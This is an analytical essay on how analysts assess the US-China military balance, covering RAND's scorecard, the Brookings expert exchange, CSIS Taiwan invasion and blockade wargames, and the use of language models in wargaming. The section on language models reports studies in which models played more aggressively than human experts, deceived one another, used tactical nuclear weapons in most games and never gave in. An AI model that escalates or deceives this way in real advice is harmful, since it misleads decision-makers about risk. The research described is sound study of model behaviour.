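An assessor begins with a competition and a scenario. One example is the undersea competition between the United States and China, in a scenario where China invades Taiwan and American submarines try to sink the troopships. In Brookings' *Who holds the advantage?*, an exchange from July 2026, three American experts all count undersea warfare as an American strength, so the case is useful for examining how such a judgment is reached.

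The scenario has to include how the war starts. Eliot Cohen's 1988 article "Toward Better Net Assessment" criticised the optimistic studies of NATO's position by Mearsheimer, Epstein and others, partly for paying too little attention to Soviet strategy and alliance politics. In a Taiwan scenario, a week's warning could determine how many submarines are in the right ocean when the war starts.

Next come the measures. The number of submarines is easy to find, but what matters in this scenario is how many troopships they could sink before the landing. Suppose ten submarines are on station, 80% of them reach a firing position, and each of those sinks four ships:

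10 × 0.80 × 4 = 32

If better Chinese sensors cut the share that reaches a firing position to 50%, the total falls to 20, a drop that would not appear in a count of submarines.

James Roche and Barry Watts, who had both worked in Marshall's office, wrote about this choice in "Choosing Analytic Measures" (1991). The Allied bombing of Germany in the Second World War shows how much it can matter. German arms production kept rising until the middle of 1944, so an analyst who measured factory output would have called the bombing a failure for most of the war. But Germany was using thousands of guns and much of its fighter force to defend its cities, and its armies in the east badly needed both. An analyst who measured that diversion would have judged the same raids more favourably.

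The assessor then follows the measures over time. John Culver, one of the three experts at Brookings, points out that Los Angeles-class submarines make up almost half of the American fleet of about 50 and are due to retire, while American yards build replacements slowly. China has three large new submarine yards, and Culver expects its newest designs to approach American standards of quietness. These trends take decades and are fairly easy to forecast. The share of submarines that reach a firing position is much harder to forecast because it depends partly on software that separates a submarine's sound from the noise of the sea. A software update could change that share in a month.

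It is more useful to compare American submarines with everything China has for hunting them than with Chinese submarines alone. To protect its troopships, China needs to find American submarines close to its own coast, which does not require an equal submarine fleet. It is buying patrol aircraft, undersea sensors and autonomous undersea vehicles to do this. The American submarines have to cross an ocean to reach the area.

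The assessor needs frank figures about both sides for this. That is difficult in practice because, as Bracken observed, ministries keep Red and Blue apart. The navy knows how many of its submarines are in dock, and the intelligence agencies know something about what China's sensors can detect, but neither piece of information is much use without the other.

An opponent's view of the balance can differ from the actual balance. If Chinese leaders believe that they can find American submarines easily, they may risk a war that they would lose. Participants at Livermore thought that leaders in Moscow and Beijing generally see the balance shifting in their favour, yet still fear an American nuclear first strike. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) found that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognise that bringing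 AI into their forces will be hard and might create vulnerabilities an enemy could exploit. Such evidence is useful but hard to interpret, because an officer who writes about a weakness may be asking for money to fix it.

Finally, the assessor states the uncertainties. In the submarine example, suppose that between 7 and 12 boats might be on station, 50% to 90% of them might reach a firing position, and each of those might sink two to six ships. The total sunk could be anywhere from 7 to about 65 ships, which is too wide a range to settle whether the invasion fails. More research would help most on the number of ships each submarine sinks, because that estimate varies by a factor of three and the other two vary by less than a factor of two.

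### RAND's scorecard of ten operations

*The U.S.-China Military Scorecard* (Heginbotham, Nixon et al., 2015) is the most thorough public application of these steps to the United States and China, though it is now a decade old. It assesses how well each side could carry out particular operations against the other. Heginbotham, Nixon and colleagues complained that most writing on China's military listed equipment or described single weapons.

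Heginbotham and the other RAND analysts chose ten operations. Four concern the air: Chinese attacks on American air bases, the fight for air superiority, American penetration of Chinese airspace, and American attacks on Chinese air bases. Two cover attacks on ships, one by each side. Defense News' *Analysis RAND Says US Facing Tough Fight With China* (2015) lists the remaining four, which deal with space, cyber and nuclear weapons. The study set the operations in two scenarios, a war over Taiwan and one over the Spratly Islands, which lie much farther from the Chinese mainland. It looked at 1996, 2003, 2010 and 2017, the last of which was a short forecast.

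The analysts graded each operation by which side had the advantage. As The Diplomat (2015) reported, a side had it if it could reach its main goals soon enough to affect the operation and its opponent would struggle to do the same. This definition is close to the idea of a military balance as the ability to achieve aims, and under it a long list of weapons is not enough for a good grade. It also means that neither side has an advantage if both would succeed or both would fail. An even grade can therefore describe very different situations, such as a short and terrible war at sea in which each navy can sink the other's ships, or one in which neither can and little happens.

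The grades were based on calculations from public data. Equipment numbers came mostly from *The Military Balance*, a yearbook by the International Institute for Strategic Studies. When Heginbotham and colleagues could not find an unclassified figure for a system's performance, they tried a range of values. They used statistical analysis, modified Lanchester equations and Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs the same battle many times, deciding each shot by chance, and counts how often each result occurs.

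The measures suited the operations. For American attacks on Chinese runways, one was "base-days of closure", the number of bases shut multiplied by the days each stays shut. As an invented example of turning this figure into a grade, suppose an attacker strikes ten air bases for a week, so the maximum is 70 base-days of closure. Analysts count the attack as a success if it causes at least 35. Each successful strike shuts a base for 18 hours, the time engineers need to fill the craters, and closures of the same base do not overlap.

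| Year | Successful strikes | Base-days closed | Does the attacker succeed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 | 4 | 3 | No |
| 2003 | 20 | 15 | No |
| 2010 | 44 | 33 | No |
| 2017 | 60 | 45 | Yes |

The grade changes between 2010 and 2017, but the attacker's largest gain came in the seven years before 2010, so a reader who saw only the grades would date the shift too late. The 2017 result also depends on how quickly engineers can repair a runway. If they learn to do it in 12 hours, the same 60 strikes close only 30 base-days and the attack fails.

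War on the Rocks has published a similar objection to assessments built on missile numbers, which is that they often treat an air base as either open or shut, when its condition depends on the pace of attack and on the defender's repairs and dispersal. A model that omits the defender's response leaves out half of the interaction that a net assessment is supposed to study. Simulations can include repair times and dispersal, so the objection is more a reason to improve the models than to abandon them.

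In their RAND study, Heginbotham and colleagues found that most trends ran strongly against the United States. China was still not close to matching American military power overall, but distance mattered so much that it could challenge American forces near its own coast without catching up. A single ranking of the two militaries would have hidden this, which is the best argument for grading by operation and by place.

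The study also went beyond diagnosis, where Marshall thought a net assessment should stop. RAND's press release *China's Military Modernization Increasingly Challenges U.S. Defense Capabilities in Asia* (2015) quotes Heginbotham as saying that the United States probably could not prevent all further erosion of the balance but could slow it by changing its operational concepts, forces and diplomacy. The US Air Force paid for the study, which may partly explain why four of the ten operations concern air power and none concerns land combat or supply. The analysts worked independently of the Air Force, and air power would be very important in either scenario, but scorecards can only show weaknesses in the operations they cover.

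RAND has since published *Key Changes in U.S. and Chinese Military Capabilities, 2017–2024*, which it lists among its work for the Air Force. The study starts in the last year the scorecard covered.

### Three verdicts from much the same facts

The Brookings exchange shows how much a verdict can depend on who gives it. Culver, Bruce Jones and Michael O'Hanlon answered the same questions about where each country is ahead and what would matter most in a war in the western Pacific. Where they addressed the same subject, their answers compare as follows. The "first island chain" is the line of islands from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines.

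| Subject | Culver | Jones | O'Hanlon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undersea warfare | US ahead, but the lead could shrink quickly | US ahead, and this matters most | US ahead |
| Air warfare | Forces now more comparable; China can contest the air beyond Taiwan | China ahead in air defence inside the first island chain | US ahead in air combat and complex air campaigns |
| Surface navies | More comparable; China has the best anti-ship missiles for now | China ahead inside the first island chain | China has more ships, but half the tonnage |
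| Space | More comparable | US ahead | No verdict |
| Nuclear weapons | More comparable | No verdict | US far ahead |
| Arms and ship production | China ahead | No verdict | China ahead |

O'Hanlon concludes that China is "not even close to parity" overall, while Jones thinks that distance and the loss of America's technological lead would probably give Beijing the upper hand in most kinds of fighting above the water, or at least let it inflict unbearable losses. These findings are compatible because O'Hanlon is comparing the two militaries across the world, and includes the raid that killed Osama bin Laden and the wars in Iraq. For a blockade, O'Hanlon mentions having argued in recent writings that the outcome would be too close to call. Culver explicitly distinguishes the overall balance from the regional one, arguing that the United States has many advantages in general but that China's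 look more relevant in a war near its coast.

Much of the disagreement disappears when everyone answers for the same scenario. The remaining differences are harder to settle. Culver and Jones disagree about space, and O'Hanlon gives far more weight than either to combat experience. American officers have fought for two decades, though never against an opponent like China. Chinese officers lack that experience, and Culver adds that Xi Jinping has dismissed at least 53% of the PLA's three- and four-star officers since 2024. There is no accepted method for estimating how years of fighting insurgents, or a purge of generals, would affect the number of ships sunk in a war.

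Experts can also talk past each other when one describes the level of the balance and another its direction. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research institute, reports that the United States still leads China militarily, but by the smallest margin since 2018 (Ng, 2026, *China closes military gap with US, reshaping balance of power in Asia*). Someone could quote the narrowing margin to alarm Washington or the remaining lead to reassure it. O'Hanlon openly has a purpose of this kind and does not want the United States to "talk itself down too much".

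AI hardly appears in the exchange. Jones expects China to use AI in cyber attacks on American satellites, and O'Hanlon considers China an equal or near-equal in most digital technology. This brief treatment is reasonable in a short discussion of a whole war, but it leaves open whether better software would change any of the verdicts in the table.

### What a scorecard for AI would contain

*National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was an early attempt to say what such an assessment should include. It drew on a study of AI that the Office of Net Assessment ran in the summer of 2016. Daniels and Chang reject the idea of a universal measure of power. They repeat Marshall's reminder that in 1938 Japan had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its output, yet built a navy that could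 challenge the American one.

They mainly argue that a major innovation changes what power consists of, so analysts should not picture AI as something that makes each aircraft or company 10% better. Railways made steel more valuable, and nuclear weapons did the same for uranium. They expect compute, data, skilled engineers and organisations that have adapted to AI to become sources of power, and some older sources to gain or lose importance. Population may count for less if machines replace soldiers and clerks, while good scientists count for more because AI multiplies what they can do.

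Of these, the adapted organisation is the easiest to overlook. Daniels and Chang note that a military can own many sensors and still lack usable data, because somebody has to clean, label and combine what the sensors collect. The military also has to watch for "data poisoning", in which an enemy plants false examples so that the software learns the wrong patterns. Medium-sized countries sometimes reorganise faster than large ones, so the country with the most chips might not be the first to benefit.

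This framework describes national power and does not grade operations. To turn it into a scorecard, an assessor has to ask what the software would do in a particular fight. Part of one might look like this:

| Operation | Possible use of AI | What to measure | How the opponent might respond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defending an air base against drones | Tracking many drones and assigning weapons to them | Flights the base can still launch each day | Decoys; attacks from several directions |
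| Hunting submarines | Picking out a submarine's sound | Share of submarines found before they can fire | Quieter boats; false noise; cut sensor cables |
| Striking an invasion fleet | Telling troopships from ferries and decoys | Troopships sunk before the landing | Disguise; jamming |
| Attacking military networks | Finding flaws in code | Hours for which a headquarters loses a service it needs | Faster repairs; isolated backups |
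| Supplying forces across an ocean | Predicting breakdowns; planning new routes | Share of units with enough fuel and ammunition after 30 days | Attacks on ports; false shipping data |

The measures are deliberately operational rather than measures of AI, because a commander cares about the accuracy of the tracking software only as far as it affects whether the base can launch aircraft. To isolate AI's contribution, the assessor can grade each operation several times, with and without the software on each side.

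Suppose a base can keep working if it stops at least 90 of the 100 drones in a raid. It stops 70 if neither side has AI, 92 if only the defender does, 50 if only the attacker does, and 78 if both do.

In this example, AI helps the defender more than the attacker, since 78 is better than 70. But the grade improves only while the defender alone has the software, because the base still fails when both sides have it.

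RAND's scorecards used seven-year intervals, which suited missiles and runways, but an assessor might have to grade AI every few months. The assessor would also keep a separate record, updated less often, of how many drones, trained operators and repair crews each side has.

The assessor also cannot safely extend a fast trend over the decades that net assessments tend to cover. Daniels and Chang cite a finding that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Ten more years at that rate would have multiplied it by about 40 billion, far beyond anything a company or government could have paid for. The trend was real and was a good reason to expect large changes, but assessors could not use it to predict how large those changes would be in 2031.

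A scorecard of military operations might cover the wrong competition. Daniels and Chang think AI could change what states try to do, as industry did when it let them grow rich without conquering land. In their example, China decides that propaganda produced and targeted by AI is its best chance of absorbing Taiwan. Every row of the scorecard could then show a secure American lead while China was absorbing Taiwan. They admit that this is speculative, and the example dates from 2021, but an assessor can allow for it with little effort by asking at each revision whether the opponent still wants what the scenario assumes. RAND's *Blind Spot Indicators for Space* (Abramson, Blanc et al., 2026) tries to catch such omissions in another field. It offers methods for assessing the US-China balance in space that are meant to supplement studies of particular technologies and reduce the risk of surprise.

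### Judgement that outsiders cannot check

The main weakness of trend-based assessment is that the analyst chooses the scenario, the measures and the weights, often for good reasons, and a reader who would have chosen differently can't easily tell how much the answer would change. A reader who doubts that ten submarines would sink 32 troopships can change any of the three numbers behind that estimate and see what happens, but the claim that China is "not even close to parity" has no such numbers to change.

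The evidence can be as hard to check as the reasoning. Heginbotham's later study with Seth Jones and Daniel Byman, *Peace Disease* (2026), examines how ready the Chinese military is for battle. It draws on firsthand accounts from military personnel and officials in the United States, Taiwan, Japan, India and elsewhere who had dealt with the PLA at sea, in the air and on land, most of whom did not want their names published. A naval officer who has watched Chinese crews at close range may well know things that no equipment database contains, and force employment matters too much to ignore. But outsiders can't question an unnamed officer, while anyone could check RAND's 2015 missile counts against published sources.

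Defenders of the method reply that false precision is worse. Participants at Livermore observed that decision-makers often prefer short, numerical answers because these convey confidence, even when they hide complexity. Analysts then focus on what is easy to count or model. Arroyo and colleagues call assessments of the present balance "more art than science" and therefore recommend focusing on trends over judgments about a single moment.

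The reply is right that an exact count of the wrong thing, such as submarines, is worse than a rough estimate of the right one, such as troopships sunk. But it does not show that judgement without numbers is more modest. The Livermore summary states without qualification that the position of America's adversaries will continue to improve over the next decade. It also suggests that a key measure for the United States is whether it could still expect to win a war. Some of the experts thought the country had both the ability and the resolve to do so, some thought it had only one of them, and some thought it had neither.

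Assessors can make their judgements easier to check without pretending to be exact. Several assessors can grade the same operation separately before discussing it, then publish the range of grades. They can also add predictions that can be tested without a war. RAND's column for 2017 included forecasts of missile forces that anyone could later compare with the real ones, though only a war could have tested its grades. For the air base, an assessor might give a 70% chance that, by the end of 2028, it will launch 40 flights on the third day of an exercise against drones flown by a team free to choose its own tactics. If a few dozen such predictions come true about as often as the assessor said they would, readers have some reason to trust that assessor's judgements on things nobody can test.

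## Wargames and simulations

RAND graded ten operations separately in its scorecard and left readers to work out how they would combine. In a war, the operations affect each other. If a country loses its air bases in the first week, its patrol aircraft can't hunt submarines in the second. Wargames are designed to capture these interactions. People play the commanders on each side, take turns making decisions, and deal with the consequences, without moving any real forces.

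### How a game settles a fight

Every wargame needs a way to decide what happens when two forces meet. In a seminar game, the teams describe their moves and a panel of umpires, often called the "white team", judges the result. Umpires can handle a move that nobody expected, but a different panel might judge the same moves differently. In a rules-based game, the designers set the chance of each result beforehand and the players roll dice.

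*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes a rules-based game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. The three researchers built the game for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Heginbotham was also the lead author of the RAND scorecard.

The designers based rules on historical precedents where good ones existed. The rate at which China can land troops, for example, draws on Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands. They built the other rules up from the probability that one weapon destroys one target. The historical method captures some of the confusion of real operations, while the probability method copes better with new technology. A designer adding AI to a game would mostly have to use probabilities, which leave out morale and confusion.

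The rule for supersonic anti-ship missiles shows how this works. About 15% of missiles fail at launch. The defender fires two interceptors at each of the others, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of success, so 9% of the missiles get past both. Electronic warfare and last-ditch defences stop 70% of those, and 10% of the remainder miss. The chance that any one missile hits is therefore

0.85 × 0.09 × 0.30 × 0.90 ≈ 0.02

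That is about one hit for every two salvos of 25 missiles. The designers then allow for a small chance that either side makes a catastrophic mistake, and turn everything into a table for a 20-sided die:

| Die roll | 1–6 | 7–13 | 14–17 | 18–19 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Result of one salvo | No hits | 1 hit | 2 hits | 3 hits | Task force destroyed |

In a demonstration of the game, Chinese bombers fire 96 missiles at three American warships. The game treats the missiles as four salvos. The dice rolls are 13, 3, 15 and 2, which produce three hits, one on each ship, and put all three ships out of action.

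The table produces worse results for the ships than the arithmetic behind it implies. If each missile had a 2% chance of hitting, about 60% of salvos would score no hits, but only 30% of die rolls give that result. The catastrophic mistakes are too rare to explain the gap. Even so, the table may still be too favorable to the ships. In the base case, an average of 7.4% of supersonic missiles hit, while in real attacks since 1967, 27% of the missiles fired at alert ships that defended themselves hit. The designers published their numbers, so readers can debate whether the table is realistic.

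A computer simulation could use the same table and roll the dice 10,000 times in seconds, but it also needs rules for what commanders do, such as "attack with the longest-range missile you have". Cancian and colleagues give an example in which aircraft run out of long-range missiles while the enemy ships still have some. The rule then sends the aircraft in close, where the ships shoot them all down. A human player would have picked another target. Repeated simulation is good for measuring how much luck affects a given plan, but games are better for discovering which plans people would try.

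### What a few dozen runs can show

CSIS ran its invasion game 24 times. In 21 of those runs, the Chinese team landed in the south of Taiwan, where the defences were thinner, although this meant fighting up the length of the island to reach the capital.

About 90% of the aircraft that the United States and its partners lost in the games' base scenario were destroyed on the ground, because the few air bases within range were crowded and mostly lacked hardened shelters. Better American fighters and better-trained pilots therefore made little difference when the designers tested them.

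In the runs with assumptions that favoured China, American losses ranged from 90 to 774 aircraft. Cancian and colleagues attribute most of this variation to American strategy, because aggressive teams rushed aircraft to bases near Taiwan and lost them there. Marshall's objection to calculations that assume equal skill applies here.

Some games are closer to experiments. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran a series of games in which the enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft, and he recorded how the players discussed their response. Games like these can show how a new technology changes people's willingness to escalate, which the equations in the earlier sections cannot.

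Wargame results do not give a probability of victory. In one CSIS game, the Chinese player tried to guard the mainland coast and invade Taiwan at the same time, and lost the whole invasion fleet in the first turn. Someone who saw only that game might have concluded that an invasion was hopeless, but other Chinese strategies did much better.

More runs help, but less than one might hope. China suffered a quick and decisive defeat in two of the three runs of the base scenario. Even if these were random draws from all the ways such a war could go, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate of such defeats would extend from about 9% to 99%.

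The designers identified 25 uncertain assumptions. Even if each could take only two values, there would be about 33.5 million combinations, so the designers had to select which to run. They did not select at random, but mostly chose assumptions that favoured China, to see whether the base result would survive. The number of Chinese victories across all 24 runs therefore mainly reflects which assumptions the designers wanted to test.

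In a CSIS series of games about nuclear war, reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024), three games ended in a global conflagration after the American team attacked Chinese cities and society with nuclear weapons. The report warns that readers can't infer the probability of nuclear use from its results, partly because nuclear use might be more or less frequent in games that fully represented political leaders.

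### The invasion games

The CSIS designers grouped their runs by how far the assumptions departed from the ones they considered most likely. The report gives both 18 and 19 as the number of pessimistic runs, and neither is consistent with the total of 24. This is another reason not to convert the results to percentages.

| Scenario | Main assumptions | Result | Average US aircraft lost | Share of Taiwan China held at the end |
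| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | The most likely value for each | Two quick Chinese defeats; one stalemate leaning against China | About 270 | 7% |
| Pessimistic | A key American missile can't hit ships at sea; usually also late US entry or weaker Taiwanese forces | Mostly stalemates; a few Chinese defeats; no clear Chinese victory | 484 | 17% |
| Optimistic | For example, US and Japanese aircraft can spread out to civilian airports | Chinese defeat in both runs | 200 | 2% |
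| Taiwan alone | Nobody comes to help | China takes the capital after ten weeks | None | All |
| "Ragnarok" | Japan stays neutral and China neutralises American bombers | Chinese victory | Not given | Not given |

The winners also suffered heavy losses. In every base run, the United States lost two aircraft carriers and 7 to 20 other large warships, and China lost at least 90% of its amphibious fleet. The carriers sank partly because, in the scenario, the United States had sent them forward before the war to deter China.

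The missile in the pessimistic runs is the JASSM-ER, an American cruise missile designed to attack targets on land. The United States would have thousands of them by 2026, but only about 450 of the purpose-built anti-ship version, and the American teams fired all of those within the first week. The JASSM-ER's ability to hit moving ships depended on its infrared target-recognition seeker and on software changes the Navy was planning. In the base case, it has a modest ability to hit them, which lets American bombers destroy the invasion fleet quickly from a safe distance. Without that ability, the Chinese fleet lasts longer and more troops get ashore.

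This is the closest the invasion games come to testing military AI. A fairly small improvement in recognising targets matters a lot because it applies to thousands of missiles the United States already owns, when it is running out of alternatives. The same software would hardly affect the war if the United States had only 50 of the missiles.

### The blockade games

*Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025) covers a second series of wargames, set in 2028, in which China tries to cut off Taiwan's shipping. Each side has four levels of escalation. China's levels range from coast guard boardings to attacks on American forces and perhaps Japan. The other side's levels range from a cautious Taiwan acting alone to American strikes on the Chinese mainland.

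The project ran 26 games. In 21 of them, the designers fixed both sides' levels of escalation and project staff played through 20 weeks of blockade. In the other five, outside experts could escalate as they liked, but they needed time to argue, so a day of play covered only three to five weeks.

The designers didn't name a winner, because a blockade succeeds when the people under it give in, and combat tables can't predict when that would happen. They reported losses, imports and electricity instead. Taiwan's natural gas ran out in about ten days in every scenario. When China used submarines and mines and the United States stayed out, 40% of inbound ships were lost, even with Taiwan making a maximum effort with resupplied munitions. Casualties rose steeply with escalation. In one scenario with both sides at the second level of escalation, Taiwan lost 2,256 people and China lost 206. At the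 highest level, the figures were 20,529 for Taiwan and its partners and 13,515 for China.

According to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), a transcript in which the designers explain the project, two of the five free games ended in a general war, although the players had been reluctant to escalate. In others, the players found a way out. The teams that ended up at war had answered what they saw as escalation with small escalations of their own, a pattern that is easier to observe by watching players than to derive from a list of weapons.

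One variation comes close to making AI a variable. It gives China missile seekers that pick out the intended ship 66% of the time instead of 33%, and lets Chinese commanders carry out part of an attack before choosing the weapons for the rest. Software could plausibly provide both. But the variation also doubles the number of missiles China can fire at a convoy in its final approach, from 200 to 400. If more ships sink, the designers can't tell how much of the increase comes from better seekers unless they also run the game with only the seekers changed.

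### Does the United States lose every Taiwan game?

People often say that the United States loses wargames about Taiwan. Much of the claim's authority comes from Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. Allison and Glick-Unterman (2021), in *The Great Military Rivalry*, report that Work publicly said the United States had lost the Pentagon's most realistic Taiwan games 18 to 0.

The claim that American forces lose every game is not literally true. The CSIS games are one counterexample, and Allison and Glick-Unterman themselves mention an Air Force game in which the United States repelled the invasion. That victory is less reassuring because the American side used weapons that the United States neither owned nor planned to develop.

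Work's narrower claim may well be true, but outsiders can't tell what it means because the games are secret and the leaks rarely say when the war takes place, what the designers assumed or what counted as a loss. Cancian and colleagues suggest several reasons why secret games might look worse for the United States than their own. Many cover only the first few days, after China has struck but before American reinforcements arrive. Many use umpires instead of published rules. Others deliberately give the opponent great abilities to find American weaknesses. David Ochmanek, a RAND analyst who has run many of these games and spoken bluntly about how badly American forces do in them, says the losses don't necessarily reflect how a war would unfold.

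A military service that wants money for a new weapon has a reason to publicise a game it lost without that weapon. If 18 games were independent tests of the same war, a side with a 15% chance of winning each game would still lose all 18 about one time in 19.

The CSIS games also have a built-in bias. They assume that Taiwan resists, and in most of them the United States joins within days and can fly from bases in Japan. The blockade series had no players from China, and the designers excluded nuclear weapons from both series.

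General John Hyten, then the second-ranking American officer, said that a team playing China "ran rings around us" in one of the secret games, and that the American side lost access to its networks almost immediately. AI software that needs those networks would have stopped working at the same moment, however well it had done in tests.

### Robots on the tabletop

In a 2020 RAND experiment, Tarraf and colleagues made AI the subject of a wargame. They used a commercial tabletop game to play two battles between Russian forces and an American company, a unit of roughly 100 to 200 soldiers. DVIDS, the American military's media service, places the exercise in the Baltic States.

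The two battles differed in how the American side controlled its robotic combat vehicles, which are small, uncrewed armoured vehicles. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks are*, human operators steered them by remote control in the first scenario, while AI controlled them in the second, set in the 2030s. The Russians had conventional armoured vehicles in both.

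Tarraf and colleagues changed the game's rules and its engagement statistics, the numbers that determine who sees and hits whom. They added rules for remotely operated vehicles, fully autonomous vehicles, and AI that makes crews more aware of their surroundings. They also gave the enemy countermeasures such as jamming. They based some of the new rules on the US Army's plans, but their autonomous vehicles could detect, identify and attack targets without a human, which the Army did not envisage.

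Changing a wargame's rules to represent AI can greatly affect its results. Suppose a vehicle spots an enemy on a roll of 4 or more on an ordinary die, and then needs another 4 or more to hit it. It has a 25% chance of scoring a hit each turn, or a 58% chance of at least one hit over three turns. If the designers decide that AI lets it spot the enemy on a 2 or more, its chance over three turns rises to 80%. This increase follows from the designers' assumption, so it isn't evidence that AI helps.

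The players' decisions are more informative. They used the robots as armed scouts and often openly as bait to draw fire. This is a sensible use for an uncrewed vehicle, and it suggests that commanders might want cheaper robots than engineers would like to build. The remotely operated vehicles had weaknesses that an opponent could easily exploit, and they compared badly with autonomous and crewed vehicles. The Russian side could stay put at little risk because the game limited reconnaissance and artillery. With more drones overhead, staying put would have been much more dangerous.

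Players on both sides also discussed the machines' limits during play and changed how they used the machines. Tarraf and colleagues consider this the method's main promise. Officers and engineers at the same table can find out which limitations would make a commander refuse a system, and write requirements that address them before anyone builds it.

The experiment couldn't show how effective such vehicles would be. The researchers said that both the play and the representation of AI needed to be more realistic. There were only two games, each with a single company, so the experiment didn't cover supply, repair or the enemy's adaptation over months. Participants could also apply what they learned in one game to the other, so it is hard to attribute a difference between the two to AI alone.

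An Army experiment at about the same time, known as 10X, showed how much learning can matter. The organisers gave an infantry platoon robots and AI and played the battle repeatedly. Breaking Defense (2019) quotes an officer who led the platoon as saying that the players needed two or three runs with all the advanced systems before they could combine air and ground robots in one coordinated attack. The officer wondered whether a new lieutenant, who would normally lead a platoon, was the right person for such a complicated job. The U.S. Army's *The 10x Tank Platoon* later called the experiment the most consequential its organisers had ever run. If they had stopped after one run, they would have measured the players' inexperience and might have mistaken it for a weakness in the robots.

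### Language models as players and umpires

More recent military experiments have mostly used AI to help people plan or run wargames, rather than representing it as a weapon in the game. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the centre's first such trial, in November 2025, which tested whether people and AI could work together in all parts of a wargame. At the US Army War College, a few seminars in the 2026 academic year used language models to speed up umpiring. War Room, the college's journal, explains that rigid rules had taken up so much attention that they interfered with learning.

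The best argument for using language models in wargames is that human players have little time. CSIS found that six hours was about the most that senior people would give to a game, and it managed only five free-play games about a blockade. Language models don't have this limit, so a designer could run thousands of games and vary one assumption at a time. They might also help players see a crisis from the other side. In *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, Davis and Bracken (2022) want AI to help players understand how an adversary might reason when it is uncertain or mistaken about its opponent.

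In a staff-college trial, two groups of 16 officers each used AI to develop plans and then play them out. Small Wars Journal reports that the two groups completed nine full turns in total in under three hours, while groups working by hand completed one or two. That is about four or five turns per AI-aided group, so the gain in speed is large but smaller than comparing nine with two suggests. The software also repeated the dice rolls hundreds of times within each turn, which shows how much luck a plan needs. The article counts the nine turns as equivalent to 900 because of this repetition, which is a mistake because the officers made only nine turns' worth of decisions.

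Thousands of games between language models would produce new decisions, but these would be made by the models rather than by human leaders. Suppose that human leaders would order a strike in 20% of crises like the one in a game, and a model does so in 40%. After 10,000 runs, the designer would know the model's rate to within about one percentage point, but that rate would still be double the human one.

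*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and several language models played the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts made broadly similar choices, but the models differed significantly on individual actions and could be more aggressive. Results also depended on which model was used, and on whether it decided for the whole team directly or first wrote out a discussion between the team's members. These simulated discussions contained surprisingly little disagreement. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, though such traits would presumably matter among real players.

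Those models are now obsolete. Better ones may imitate people more closely, but greater ability doesn't guarantee it. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states against one another in 21 games. The models were fairly sophisticated players that reasoned about each other's intentions and tried to deceive each other, but they used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and none ever chose to give in. No real leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because real crises have seldom come as close to war as these games did. Payne concludes that such simulations could be valuable if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning.

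Models are difficult to calibrate for the wars that matter most to these assessments. Researchers can compare a model with American experts, but the experts who play China in Washington are guessing how Chinese commanders would act. A model that learns to imitate them will also reproduce their mistakes.

Language models are also risky as umpires. A model that judges each move from a description has the same weakness as a white team of human umpires, since two wordings of the same attack might get different results and nobody can inspect the rule behind them. That may not matter in a classroom, but for analysis it would be safer to have the model translate a player's order into a formal move and then use a published combat table to determine the result.

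Searching for strategies is a better use of a model, because the model doesn't have to resemble anyone. The CSIS designers found that they settled on a few favourite plans after several runs, and they relied on outside players to try others. Most of the new ideas failed, but a few were better than anything the designers had thought of. A model could try thousands of landing plans, and people could then replay the most successful ones against a human opponent.

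## Statistical and historical studies of what predicts advantage

Wargames show how people might fight a hypothetical war, but political scientists can also study past wars. They take an indicator, such as steel output or army size, note which side it favoured before each war, and count how often that side won. This gives a direct estimate of the indicator's predictive validity.

A raw success rate can make an indicator look more useful than it is, because the indicator's value depends on how much it improves on a simple guess. If attackers have won 65% of a set of wars, an indicator that picks the winner 65% of the time is no more accurate than always picking the attacker.

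### The Composite Index of National Capability

Most statistical studies of war measure power with the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). It comes from the Correlates of War project, which the political scientist J. David Singer started at the University of Michigan in the 1960s. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, says it is hard to find a study of conflict that doesn't use CINC.

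The index has six components. For each one, an analyst works out a country's share of the world total, then averages the six shares. A score of 1 would mean that one country had all the world's soldiers, steel, people and so on. Here are two invented countries:

| Component | A's share of the world total | B's share of the world total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military spending | 20% | 5% |
| Military personnel | 10% | 15% |
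| Iron and steel production | 5% | 30% |
| Energy consumption | 15% | 15% |
| Total population | 4% | 20% |
| Urban population | 6% | 15% |
| CINC score (average) | 10% | 16.7% |

To compare the two, researchers usually divide A's score by the sum of both scores. This is the capability ratio:

10 / (10 + 16.7) ≈ 0.37

A ratio below one half means that B looks stronger, even though A spends four times as much on its forces. B's lead comes from the three rows for steel and population. Without them, A would lead B, 15% to about 12%.

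Steel production and urban population were reasonable indicators of which countries could sustain a war in 1914, but they are much poorer indicators now. CINC ranked the Soviet Union above the United States for most of the 1970s and 1980s, and in 2012 it gave China about 22% of the world's capabilities and the United States about 14%. Building the world's largest chip industry would barely change a country's score.

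Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, objects to the averaging itself. Soldiers and steel have no common unit, so anyone who adds them up has to choose the weights more or less arbitrarily, and then tends to check the result by whether the ranking looks right. Kitchen also thinks the index can't forecast whether one state can impose its will on another, although analysts have used it for that purpose. Scholars wanted a rough measure for studying how great powers balance one another over long periods.

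### Barely better than guessing

*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) measures how well the capability ratio forecasts the outcomes of militarized disputes, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. Few of these disputes became wars, and most ended with no winner, so a forecast has to give the probability that each state wins and the probability that neither does.

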